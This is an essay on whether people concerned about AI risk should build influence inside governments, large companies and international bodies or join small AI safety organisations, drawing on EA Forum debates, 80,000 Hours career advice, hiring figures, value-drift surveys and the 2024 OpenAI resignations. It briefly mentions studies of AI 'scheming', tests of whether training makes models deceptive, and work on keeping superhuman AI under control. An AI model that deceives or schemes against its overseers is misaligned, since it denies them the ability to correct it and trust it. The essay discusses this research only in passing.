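# Building influence over AI risk inside large institutions rather than small safety organisations

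## The career choice and how the debate began

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control. People who want to lower those risks can join small organisations that exist for that purpose, or they can join governments, large companies or international bodies, where AI risk is one concern among many and most colleagues rarely think about it. The small organisations offer the company of people with the same aim, but the large institutions have most of the money and nearly all of the legal power.

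Much of the argument about this choice took place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and an early source of funding and staff for AI safety work. Members post and debate essays on a website called the EA Forum. Many also take career advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded in 2011. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to careers that help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) go well. Its views affect where people work. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 people had reported significant changes to their career plans as a result of its work.

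### Two kinds of employer

A small aligned organisation is a small employer, usually a nonprofit, whose mission and staff both aim to reduce AI risk. Some do technical research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Others study policy, campaign, or train newcomers. In a survey of the field commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens identified 77 organisations and reviewed 34 areas of interest. Its first key finding was that the field neglects communication and advocacy that gets policies implemented. This matters for the career choice because governments implement most policy.

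A large institution has other main purposes and employs mostly people who do not put AI risk first. The US Commerce Department, for example, has a bureau that controls exports of advanced AI chips and a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded as the US AI Safety Institute, that tests AI models, but most of the department's staff work on things like trade, weather and the census. An institution's purpose and its staff's priorities matter more here than its headcount. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review, recommends the path to people who suit it but warns that they will work mainly with colleagues who are not prioritising AI safety.

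Frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, don't fit neatly into this division. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are commercial, powerful and in competition with one another, which puts them with the large institutions. But they also employ many people who worry about AI risk, some of whom took the job for that reason. A safety researcher at one of these firms may have more like-minded colleagues than a ministry official will meet in a whole career.

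The work can also add to the danger that drew the person there. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* concludes that "it's complicated", because such a job is the best option for some readers but some of the jobs might be extremely harmful. It says that anyone who takes one has to be willing to leave. Arden Koehler (2024) posted a revised version on the EA Forum and explained that events since the first version of June 2023 had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about this kind of work.

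People also move between AI companies, government and small organisations. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI staff, cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. And it credits current employees who objected to the company's political activities with winning clarifications and commitments. Experience at these companies is good evidence of how money and competition affect people who were already worried about AI when they joined, but weaker evidence about a lone official whose colleagues have never considered the subject.

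### Four terms

Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that let a person do more later. An intern in the US Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that the contacts and inside knowledge gained there may advance a career more than an AI-focused job that offers neither.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened if someone else had. If the runner-up for a research post would have written nearly the same papers, the counterfactual impact of the person hired is small, however good the papers are.

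Value drift is a change in a person's values or commitments over time. The change can be an improvement, but in this debate the term usually means a move away from the aim that led someone to take the job. For example, a graduate might join a bank to learn management before moving into AI safety, but no longer want to move ten years later.

A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked policy change becomes possible. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, vastly expanding government surveillance.

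### The pull towards effective altruism jobs

In early 2019, a pseudonymous writer posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum. The writer had applied for 20 positions in the EA community within 12 months and received no offers. The post spread much further than the writer expected, and others in the community began to ask why so many capable people were competing for so few jobs.

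Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, gave a long answer that March in *The career and the community*. He argued that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, and that this usually meant working somewhere other than an EA organisation. He said the movement had first told people it lacked money, then that it lacked talent, and that the second message had led recent graduates to pursue jobs they could not get. 80,000 Hours had since tried to correct that message by saying the movement lacked people with specific skills, but Ngo thought this was still too narrow. He was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, largely because its founder Jason Matheny and his team had contacts, credentials and a working knowledge of US politics, which seemed to him as important as their skills.

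Ngo took the case for starting at an EA organisation seriously but disputed most of it. One argument is that such a job teaches exactly the skills that matter for doing good. He replied that the most important skills transfer, so someone who has led one team can lead most others. Another is that the job builds a network of people with the same values. He thought the returns from this fell off quickly, and that contacts outside the movement did more to extend the movement's overall reach. A third is that the job lets a person do important work straight away, but he guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become worth more than the cost of their pay and supervision. He conceded that colleagues who share a person's values may help those values last, and he called value drift a serious concern without offering an answer to it.

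He also had an explanation for why people kept applying. The people who give out funding and career advice in the movement tend to work at EA organisations themselves, and younger members admire them and want to stay in their circle. Each organisation reasonably encourages as many applications as it can get. Applicants see how many others are applying and conclude that the jobs must be the best ones, which makes the jobs even more selective and prestigious. 80,000 Hours could point to pages where it had always recommended other paths, and Ngo did not dispute this, but he complained that true statements on a website do little to counter a strong social incentive.

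He thought that incentive led people to forget about counterfactual impact. He asked whether the gap between the fifth- and sixth-best applicants to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large EA funder, was bigger than the difference the fifth could make by spreading EA ideas at a leading think tank outside the movement. A commenter on the later Forum post *Why More EAs Should Work in Government* argued that at an aligned charity, the person who would otherwise get the job would also be trying to do as much good as possible. But the other candidate for a job at the US agriculture department would probably focus on whatever managers measure, and would not spend political capital on a change in procurement rules that could help millions of animals.

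This is a strong argument for the large institution, but it has a drawback the commenter did not mention. The opportunities remain because nobody rewards officials for taking them. An official who wants to take them therefore has to keep caring about them through years of praise and promotion for something else, which is when one would expect values to drift.

Ngo's best-known example concerns the World Bank. Senior executives there can influence whole governments, so it would be valuable to have some who share the movement's aims, but it would be irresponsible to tell a student to stake a career on becoming one. Ngo suggested trying for a couple of years, after which a person should know whether a senior post is within reach. If it isn't, they can try another field or take their experience back to an EA organisation, where they could plausibly be worth more than ten times as much as a new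 graduate. He was very uncertain of that figure and gave no data for it. It depends on his assumption that people's early work matters far less than their later work.

The example contains two plans that are easy to confuse. One is to learn in a large institution and then leave for a small one. The other is to stay, rise, and use the position. The first requires people to keep their values for a few years and then act on them, while the second requires them to keep those values for decades among colleagues with other priorities, and also to win promotion. Ngo's points about mentorship and transferable skills are plausible, though he gives no evidence for them, and most support the first plan. The main support for the second is the World Bank example and his worry that a country might be ready for a political campaign when everyone suited to run it had already left politics.

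### From consolation to first choice

A second Forum post from 2019, *Keeping everyone motivated*, began with the disappointed applicants. Its author, who was finishing a doctorate in environmental science, saw newcomers learn of two respectable ways to contribute: direct work on an important problem, or earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Most wanted direct work but few could get it, and the author feared that the rest would associate effective altruism with rejection and drift away. The author proposed a third option, in which people stay in their own field and try to move it in a better direction while local EA groups keep them committed, for decades if necessary. The author admitted that it might be next to impossible for one person to shift a field.

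One commenter pointed out that the academics best placed to steer their fields are also the ones EA organisations would most like to hire, so the advice would reach those who least needed it. Another, from the London group, said that most members there already combined an ordinary career with some donating and volunteering, and could not see who would disagree. EA jobs may have attracted people much more strongly in some circles than in others, but nobody in the exchange had measured this.

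An 80,000 Hours employee replied that the post did not go far enough. *Keeping everyone motivated* had presented careers "outside of the highest impact EA organizations" as a good life for people whom those organisations turned down, and that wording in its subtitle implied that the best jobs were inside them. The employee thought that the overwhelming majority of high-impact roles were elsewhere, in governments, foundations, intergovernmental agencies, large companies and universities, and that most people interested in effective altruism should pursue such roles from the start. The employee also acknowledged that 80,000 Hours was biased in the vacancies it highlighted, because it tended to pick ones it knew of through the movement.

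80,000 Hours had made a case of this kind before the debate began. In January 2019 it published Niel Bowerman's *Working in US AI policy*, which urged a significant number of Americans to build expertise for government work on AI. 80,000 Hours based it on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and a number of outside advisers and researchers. The organisation thought there was room for hundreds of people and called the path "high-risk, high-reward", with "a chance" of little social impact over a whole career. The July 2023 revision changed this to "a significant chance".

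A notice on the article now directs readers to its November 2025 replacement, *The US AI policy landscape*. The newer guide largely assumes that government work is appealing and mostly discusses which offices to aim for. It still tells people early in their careers to avoid "tunnel vision" on AI roles. But 80,000 Hours adds that anyone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years should probably move into AI work sooner, for instance by taking a short master's degree instead of a doctorate. Ngo had advised people to build now and contribute later, without setting such a deadline.

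It is hard to say how many people have taken the advice. One commenter on *Why More EAs Should Work in Government* put the share of the movement planning to work in government or policy at about 10%, with another 14% undecided. The 2024 EA Survey, with 2,078 respondents, is consistent with that: 12.8% of highly engaged respondents and 7.2% of less engaged ones gave government and policy as their main career strategy. Research was the most common strategy overall at 18.5%, followed by earning to give at 15%. These figures cover every cause, not only AI, and some policy work is done at think tanks rather than in government. No one knows how well the respondents represent the movement. The post claimed that for every member at a federal agency or state department, a dozen work in universities, nonprofits or think tanks, but it gave no source. Another commenter suspected that more members work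 in government than the movement realises.

Another objection in the same thread was that advice to send more people into government is incomplete unless it specifies which work should get fewer people as a result. For AI risk, the obvious candidate is work at small aligned organisations, and this is where the two sides disagree. Supporters of large institutions think most people who want to reduce AI risk will do more good where the money, authority and technology already are, because few others there will push for safety. Those who favour small organisations think most people can do more by joining colleagues who share their aim, because they can start working directly on the problem without years of compromise first.

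They disagree about whether people keep their values inside an institution that rewards other things, and about whether influence gained there comes soon enough and lasts. An official who needs fifteen years to reach a senior post will miss a decision made in the next five, and a change of government may undo a rule that took years to win.

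## The case for working inside large institutions

### Power over rules and money

The main argument for working inside large institutions is that governments and large companies can do things a nonprofit cannot. In its November 2025 guide to US policy careers, 80,000 Hours distinguishes informal powers from formal ones, which are legal authorities such as the power to fund research, regulate companies or sue them. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can block an American company from selling advanced AI chips abroad when the sale could threaten national security. Chip companies can ignore a think tank's paper on which chips to control, even if the paper is excellent.

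Control of a budget is also a formal power. US departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, $1 billion on AI supercomputing and $69 million on national AI research institutes, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Few officials have any say over sums as large as the federal ones, but one who directed 2% of the supercomputing money to safety research would move $20 million in a year.

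Informal powers include setting agendas, coordinating other bodies and persuading them. For example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy brought federal agencies together to discuss how to manage AI risks and evaluate AI systems. 80,000 Hours thinks this coordination helped shape how the agencies spent their money, even though the office did not control it.

Informal power is a weaker reason to join a large institution, because small ones can have it too. A think tank whose staff have won the trust of a few congressional offices may affect a bill more than most civil servants do. But outsiders can't count on such influence. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, as saying that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if people judged them by whether governments carried out their policies.

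Power also makes mistakes more harmful. 80,000 Hours warns in its 2026 review of US government work that an official might tie AI safety to one political camp, reassure people about risks that aren't under control, or suppress technology that would have done a lot of good. A misguided law is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. So the argument from power only applies to people with good judgement about policy.

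### Turning decisions into working policy

The same review cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Public demand doesn't guarantee useful rules, though, and 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. If Congress required safety tests for powerful AI models, someone would still have to decide which models count as powerful, what the tests must cover, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails. Agencies would disagree about who was in charge, and companies might challenge the wording in court. A careless answer to any of these questions could leave the law with little effect, and most of the people who answer them work in government.

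80,000 Hours uses the American opioid epidemic as its example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly dealt with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. The example better illustrates the need for someone to keep working on a policy after it passes, and notice when the threat changes, than the harm of poor execution. An agency could have carried out the prescription rules perfectly and still failed to address illegal fentanyl. The need for continued attention may be greater in AI, which changes faster than the drug trade.

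Implementation also gives junior people a chance to influence policy. Politicians can't master every subject they vote on, so they often defer to agency experts and congressional staff. A young staffer who understands AI models and has a senator's trust may shape the senator's view of a whole bill. That trust takes time to earn, and 80,000 Hours advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step. It names no junior employee who has changed an AI policy this way, so the claim rests on its general account of how Washington works.

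One capable hire may have a larger effect in state governments, which have smaller staffs and less technical expertise. States also have AI laws to carry out. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, introduces safety incident reporting, and protects whistleblowers.

### Being there when the window opens

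When a crisis suddenly makes a policy possible, governments turn to people they already know. The 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of COVID-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists almost overnight became advisers whom officials trusted with major decisions. Someone who takes up a subject only after the crisis begins may be too late.

The reasons for this are practical as well as social. Most White House jobs require a security clearance, which can take from a few months to more than a year. Twelve days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed an order creating sanctions to freeze terrorist organisations' assets. Nobody could have recruited and cleared a new team of experts in that time.

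The COVID-19 example supports early preparation more clearly than government employment. 80,000 Hours doesn't say where the biosecurity specialists worked before the pandemic, and an expert at a university or a small nonprofit can also advise officials when asked. Working inside government helps most when a decision must be made within hours or days, or when it depends on classified information.

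### Choices that nobody rewards

The commenter on *Why More EAs Should Work in Government* who compared a charity worker with an agriculture official called the difference "orthogonal impact", meaning good that a job allows a person to do but does not measure or reward. A congressional staffer, for instance, is promoted for serving the boss well and gets no credit for adding a sentence that could save lives to an obscure bill.

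The person a ministry hires and the runner-up would do the official duties about equally well, so the person hired makes a difference by using the freedom the job leaves to do things the runner-up probably wouldn't do at all. On this view, an ordinary official who cares about AI risk could make more difference than an excellent researcher whose runner-up was nearly as good.

Officials might have some freedom to act on AI risk through procurement. An official who buys AI software for a department could require the supplier to report serious failures, even if managers only track the price and delivery date. National security looks like another opportunity, since 80,000 Hours says relatively few people in that field know the full range of risks from advanced AI.

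It is hard to say how much good this does in practice. The commenter gave hypothetical cases, and the closest real example comes from animal welfare. An advocacy group in Southeast Asia credits one employee of a well-known retailer with pushing through a switch to cage-free eggs, which the group believes would probably have failed without an insider. The employee then persuaded other food companies to follow. This is the group's own account, but it shows how an insider can help, because the other companies listened to someone from their own industry when they might have dismissed a campaigner.

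The argument is harder to apply in government than in a shop. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that government roles carry an expectation of impartiality, which limits how openly funders and career groups can promote them. An official's job can include asking for failure reports because the department would benefit from them, but not quietly pursuing an aim that ministers have not chosen. If that came out, colleagues would have reason to distrust the next person who raised AI risk.

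### Many applicants and few openings

A simpler argument is that most people who want to work at a small AI safety organisation can't get a job at one. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of a MATS research fellowship, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) found that many such fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though she still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026.

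AI safety organisations advertise few jobs for people early in their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight such organisations on 17 June 2026 and classed only 6%, or about four jobs, as open to early-career applicants. The count leaves out unadvertised jobs and organisations without a public feed of vacancies.

Individual vacancies attract many applications. One employer received 670 for a single post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a Forum post about experienced professionals trying to enter the field. *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the challenge of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. Some public vacancies in animal advocacy also receive 500 to 2,000 applications.

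With this many applicants, the runner-up may be nearly as good as the person hired. A hiring manager quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. MATS compared its fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. It concluded that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy". MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so it can't show how the others would have done, but a narrow miss is still weak evidence about a rejected applicant's ability.

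The same organisations leave posts empty for months, which is a difficulty for this argument. Experienced applicants told the interviewers that some employers would rather have a vacancy than risk hiring the wrong person. Żurek reports that openings for generalists often draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. She found shortages of senior operations staff and of senior researchers who can supervise others, and some evidence of a shortage of experienced political operators. If one of these people turns down a job at a small organisation, the post may stay empty, in which case taking it would have had a large counterfactual impact.

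So on these numbers, large institutions are the better choice mainly for people at the start of their careers. The numbers also lend some support to Richard Ngo's plan of learning in a large institution and then leaving for a small one, since small organisations lack experience. But that plan depends on employers recognising the experience. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety work.

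Government jobs are not easy to get either. White House posts are among the hardest, and federal agencies can take months to reply to an application. According to 80,000 Hours, the exception is state government, where there is less competition.

### Learning from people who disagree

Supporters also hope that people in ordinary institutions will correct the movement's mistakes. Transformer describes AI safety as a field in which funders, researchers and company staff often know one another socially, and a few ideas can dominate because everyone hears them from the same people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for his own team, told the site that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet.

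Transformer gives two examples of the problems this may cause. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, kept reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to research on ape language from 50 years ago. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into what they saw.

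An official who has to defend an AI rule to people who dislike it will hear objections that would not come up in an office full of allies. That is an advantage, though Transformer's article is mainly about the loss of scrutiny from universities and peer review, and does not recommend government careers. The social circle it describes also includes the frontier AI companies. Someone who leaves a safety nonprofit in Berkeley for a company's safety team in San Francisco may keep the same friends and hear much the same opinions.

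Some supporters also want the movement's ideas to spread into the institution. A commenter on *A critique of the EA community's approach to influencing non-EA actors* had interviewed grantmakers at private US foundations and found none who said that effective altruism had influenced their grants. About a quarter were openly hostile to the idea. This could be a reason to place people inside such foundations, since persuasion from outside has not worked. It also suggests that insiders would do better to appeal to the institution's own aims than to effective altruism.

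### Governments, companies and international bodies

The case is strongest for governments, where legal power is greatest and few colleagues will be working on AI risk. Many companies, by contrast, already employ people to work on it. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised jobs on a Google DeepMind team that aims to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The runner-up for one of those jobs probably shares that aim, so the argument about unrewarded choices applies little better there than at a charity. The case for joining such a team depends instead on access to the company's models and decisions, but joining also risks helping to build what one fears. The argument about unrewarded choices may fit better in a company's purchasing or legal department, where fewer applicants will have thought about AI risk.

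The published argument for working in international bodies is thin. 80,000 Hours' *Program manager in international organisations* suggests that the influence of places like the World Bank and the United Nations gives their staff a chance of substantial impact, but it also says that "we don't yet have a good understanding of this area". The 80,000 Hours job board calls the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a key player in international AI policy, but doesn't explain what a person working there could change. The November 2025 guide mentions international organisations only in a note, next to journalism and running for office.

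The Forum post *EA and the United Nations* makes a fuller case for the UN, which works directly with governments and has a mandate recognised by more countries than any other organisation's. But the UN works in countries at their governments' request, and the post is about development goals rather than AI. Staff at the UN or the OECD would mostly have to rely on informal power. A definition or testing standard that many countries copied could matter a great deal, but someone would need to show that countries copy them often enough to justify a career there.

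The European Union is an exception because it can make and enforce law. A 2026 listing on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised work in the safety unit of the EU AI Office, helping to enforce the EU's AI Act. That work is much closer to a government job than to one at the OECD. The commenter on *A critique of the EA community's approach to influencing non-EA actors* reported a top-ten list from the Effective Institutions Project, a group that studies which institutions are most worth improving. The list focused on the long-term future, and the EU was the only international body on it. The rest were technology companies and national political bodies such as the US Congress and China's Politburo.

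### Where the people would come from

*Why More EAs Should Work in Government* suggested that at least 20 of every 100 effective altruists choosing a career should enter government, roughly double the share a commenter quoted from the movement's survey. The commenter asked which areas should lose people and wanted a proper comparison. Supporters of the proposal would have to name a field that could give up half its staff without much loss, and say what those people would achieve in government.

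Nobody in the thread supplied one. The most direct reply was that too many effective altruists do intellectual work and too few build power and relationships. The commenter called this an intuition based on what the movement admires and what its members enjoy, and guessed that about the right number of people were making policy in think tanks and the executive branch, but too few were working in party politics, organising and fundraising. This answers the objection by conceding part of the post's claim. Another commenter agreed that people's tastes may distort their judgement of which careers do most good.

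Hiring figures in AI safety show that the crowding is among junior applicants, so sending some of them into government would not take anyone away from a small organisation. Żurek's evidence suggests that organisations would find it harder to spare their senior people. Redirecting junior applicants only helps if they suit the work, and someone who has spent two years training for technical research may have little interest in politics.

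The objection also has less force against a separate appeal that 80,000 Hours made in 2026 to people who already have influence. A regulator who takes up AI risk at 45, for example, leaves no gap at a safety nonprofit and has already put in the years it takes to become influential. On the page where it tells OpenAI staff about Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours also addresses politicians, regulators, campaign staff, journalists, academics, and professionals in fields such as law, finance and education. It gives each group a reason to act soon. Employees of frontier AI companies have rare expertise and influence that may not last. Public figures can speak about AI while opinion has not yet divided clearly along party lines. Lawyers, teachers and financial professionals can shape how their fields respond to AI because people in those fields are still working out what it means for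 them.

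## Whether people keep their aims inside, and the case for small organisations

### Working where everyone shares the aim

Nobody at a small aligned organisation has to argue that AI risk deserves attention. A researcher there who suspects that a training method makes AI models deceptive can start testing it that week. At a large company, the same researcher may have to persuade a manager to pay for the tests, then defend them whenever another project needs the computers. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and 80,000 Hours says the team had reportedly not been given the promised computing power.

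Staff at small organisations can also speak more freely in public. A civil servant can't campaign against a minister's AI policy, and a company researcher who criticises a product launch risks their salary and shares. This independence can be hard to regain, and 80,000 Hours warns that governments and outside evaluators may be wary of hiring someone who still owns part of an AI company.

A small organisation can also judge its staff by whether they reduce the risk, while a ministry rewards other things. In practice, though, a funder often does the judging, so the director of a nonprofit may have to argue with a foundation instead of a manager.

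These advantages start on the first day. Someone who joins a large institution to gain influence is betting that they will still want to use it for the same purpose years later.

### Three changes that look alike

Someone might join a transport ministry at 25, planning to move into AI policy, and still be working on roads at 35. She may have stopped caring about AI risk. She may care as much as ever but have two children and no energy for a job search. Or she may have concluded, for good reasons, that preventing road deaths is a better use of her time. An acquaintance who only knows where she works can't tell which explanation is right.

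This problem came up in the comments on *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018), an early attempt to measure such drift. A commenter who had recently had a baby found that people in the movement assumed she no longer wanted a high-impact career, though nobody assumed this of the child's father. She pointed out that the assumption could come true, because members often share opportunities informally and may leave out people they think have lost interest.

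Savoie agreed that a change in values differs from a change in behaviour, and expected changed values to lead to changed behaviour over time. The commenter thought people more often change their behaviour first and then adjust their values to match. If the commenter is right, an official who does nothing about AI risk for ten years may come to care less about it, even if no colleague ever argues against it.

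A justified change of mind is the hardest to identify, because most people think their own changes of mind are justified. One rough check is whether the same arguments persuade informed people whose pay and friendships don't depend on what they conclude.

### Counting who stayed

Savoie looked at people he had met during his first year in effective altruism, about five years earlier, who had identified with the movement for at least six months, had acted on it, such as by running a local group, and had stayed in touch with him. He put 16 of these 38 people in a "50%" group and 22 in a "10%" group, using donations as a rough label for how large a part altruism played in their lives. Someone who worked long hours for an EA organisation could be in the 50% group without donating half their income. He counted a noticeable fall in overall involvement as drift, but not a switch from one cause to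 another.

After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still at their original level. The other 21 had become less involved, and nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher one. Savoie put the drift at about 30% in the 50% group and 60% in the 10% group, but his own counts give 44% and 64%. He later estimated that about three quarters of those who left the 50% group had only fallen to the 10% level, so perhaps two of the 16 had stopped altogether.

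These figures can't show that employers cause drift. Savoie did not compare people by employer, and the reasons he heard included leaving university, moving city, changing workplace, marrying and having children. A graduate may go through several of these changes at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The sample also had only 16 people, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate of drift could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. The sample was not random, because Savoie tended to lose touch with people who left, so he may have missed some of the drift.

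Later counts were more encouraging about the most involved people. A commenter on Savoie's post judged that about 75% of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. The other quarter seems to be the four people the commenter listed as "unknown", one of whom later returned to work at the Centre.

A larger count covered 69 people who had attended a weekend retreat in 2014. Six years later, about 10 had dropped out of the EA movement and its usual careers. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, and 20 were working at EA organisations. This could be because like-minded colleagues keep people committed, or because the most committed people get those jobs.

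Some effective altruists object that "value drift" often just means leaving the community. About 1,500 people took the EA Survey in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined the community by 2014, which suggests that roughly 40% had left. But that 40% would include an official who was busy with AI policy and ignored the survey.

The difference between the two rates matters most for long plans. If people kept drifting at the rate Savoie found, 28% would still be as involved after eight years and 4% after twenty. At the retreat's drop-out rate, about 80% and 60% would remain. The two rates measure different things, since Savoie also counted people who stayed but did less, and both probably fall the longer someone has been involved. If Richard Ngo was right that experience can make someone ten times as valuable as a new graduate, his plan to spend a few years elsewhere looks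 good even at Savoie's rate, but a plan to spend twenty years rising through a ministry does not.

### Frontier AI companies as a test

Working at a frontier AI company is a hard test of whether people keep their aims, because the job offers high pay, prestige and admired colleagues. The 80,000 Hours review is the most careful assessment of these jobs, though its last substantial update was in August 2024. The review acknowledges that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

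The main benefit of working inside is access: a safety researcher there can work with stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators than most outsiders have, and someone who writes safety rules can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Good practice can also spread between companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to hold back more dangerous models influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the following year.

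Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may change their views because of those around them rather than for reasons they would endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but someone who joins because a company isn't worried enough may gradually become less worried too. Some employees also stay after they think they should leave, because salaries are high and the shares often reward people for staying.

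The review's biggest concern is that employees may speed up dangerous AI. It says this concern applies to the vast majority of jobs, including sales and recruitment, because they help the company succeed, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Safety work can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and so probably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this safety research still reduces risk overall.

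Applicants sometimes reply that if they refused a harmful job, someone else would do it. 80,000 Hours rejects this because a job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. The companies also hire fast and pay well, which suggests they are short of talent, so another good recruit probably means more work gets done. It is also common sense that people shouldn't do something harmful just because others would.

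This is a problem for the case for large institutions, which relies on the assumption that a small organisation's runner-up would have done nearly as well. If an offer from OpenAI is evidence of ability, an offer from a nonprofit should be too. But the point about talent applies less well to nonprofits, because one with money for a single post will hire one person however many good people apply, while a company that is growing quickly may hire them all.

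### The argument for always refusing

Some people in AI safety go further than 80,000 Hours and advise any engineer who asks against working at a frontier AI company. They think commercial pressure will distort employees' views, and that most of the safety work there either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to keep going. They cite Ngo, later a research scientist at OpenAI, as someone who saw the distortion himself.

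They are just as doubtful about steering a company from inside. A new employee would have to reach an influential position at a company committed to speed without adopting its view, then oppose its financial interests and survive the backlash. They have more sympathy for people who stay to raise the alarm. But junior staff may never see the crucial information, and a whistleblower who speaks too early may lose access to it.

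One reply is that safety research does little good if nobody inside the companies can apply it. Opponents answer that a company's ordinary engineers could follow a good published method. They may be right about finished methods, but applying unfinished research usually takes people who understand it well enough to adapt it.

Another reply is that the stakes are high enough to make tiny improvements valuable. If the companies have even a 20% chance of making superhuman AI safe, an employee who raised that to 20.01% would have done an enormous amount of good. An opponent tested this with invented numbers, supposing that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. If either group's success would be enough and the two chances are independent, the employee's improvement only helps in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it raises the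 overall chance of success by 0.002 percentage points. That gain disappears if the same work speeds up AI enough to cut the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, because their success matters in the 80% of cases where the companies fail.

The person who had made the argument replied that these probabilities were unrealistic, and the 80% does look too high. The more basic disagreement is about whether safety research at the companies can work at all. People who think it can't will see only downsides to joining, however well employees keep their values.

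People outside the company can help employees notice that they are drifting, and 80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on it. It is less clear how blunt those friends should be. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked members not to judge people in safety jobs at these companies who hadn't asked for feedback. The commenter Habryka disagreed, partly because companies can easily label jobs "AI safety" when they mainly increase revenue. Friends aren't much of a safeguard if they never raise this concern, but if they shun people who take the jobs, those people will have only their colleagues to talk to.

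### What happened at OpenAI

The people who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had apparently kept their aims but lacked the power to achieve them, which is evidence that working at these companies does not change everyone's aims. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its staff. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after the resignations.

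Such cases can mislead, because the news covers people who resign in protest but not those who slowly stop worrying. OpenAI also made protest harder. Until May 2024, it used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. It ended the practice after a public outcry. In January 2026, it published a revised policy that protects employees' right to raise concerns, including about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026).

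Employees as a group have a lot of leverage, but they don't always use it for safety. In 2023, Sutskever led an attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board fired Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board.

According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026. The group is a super PAC (it can spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given it $25 million.

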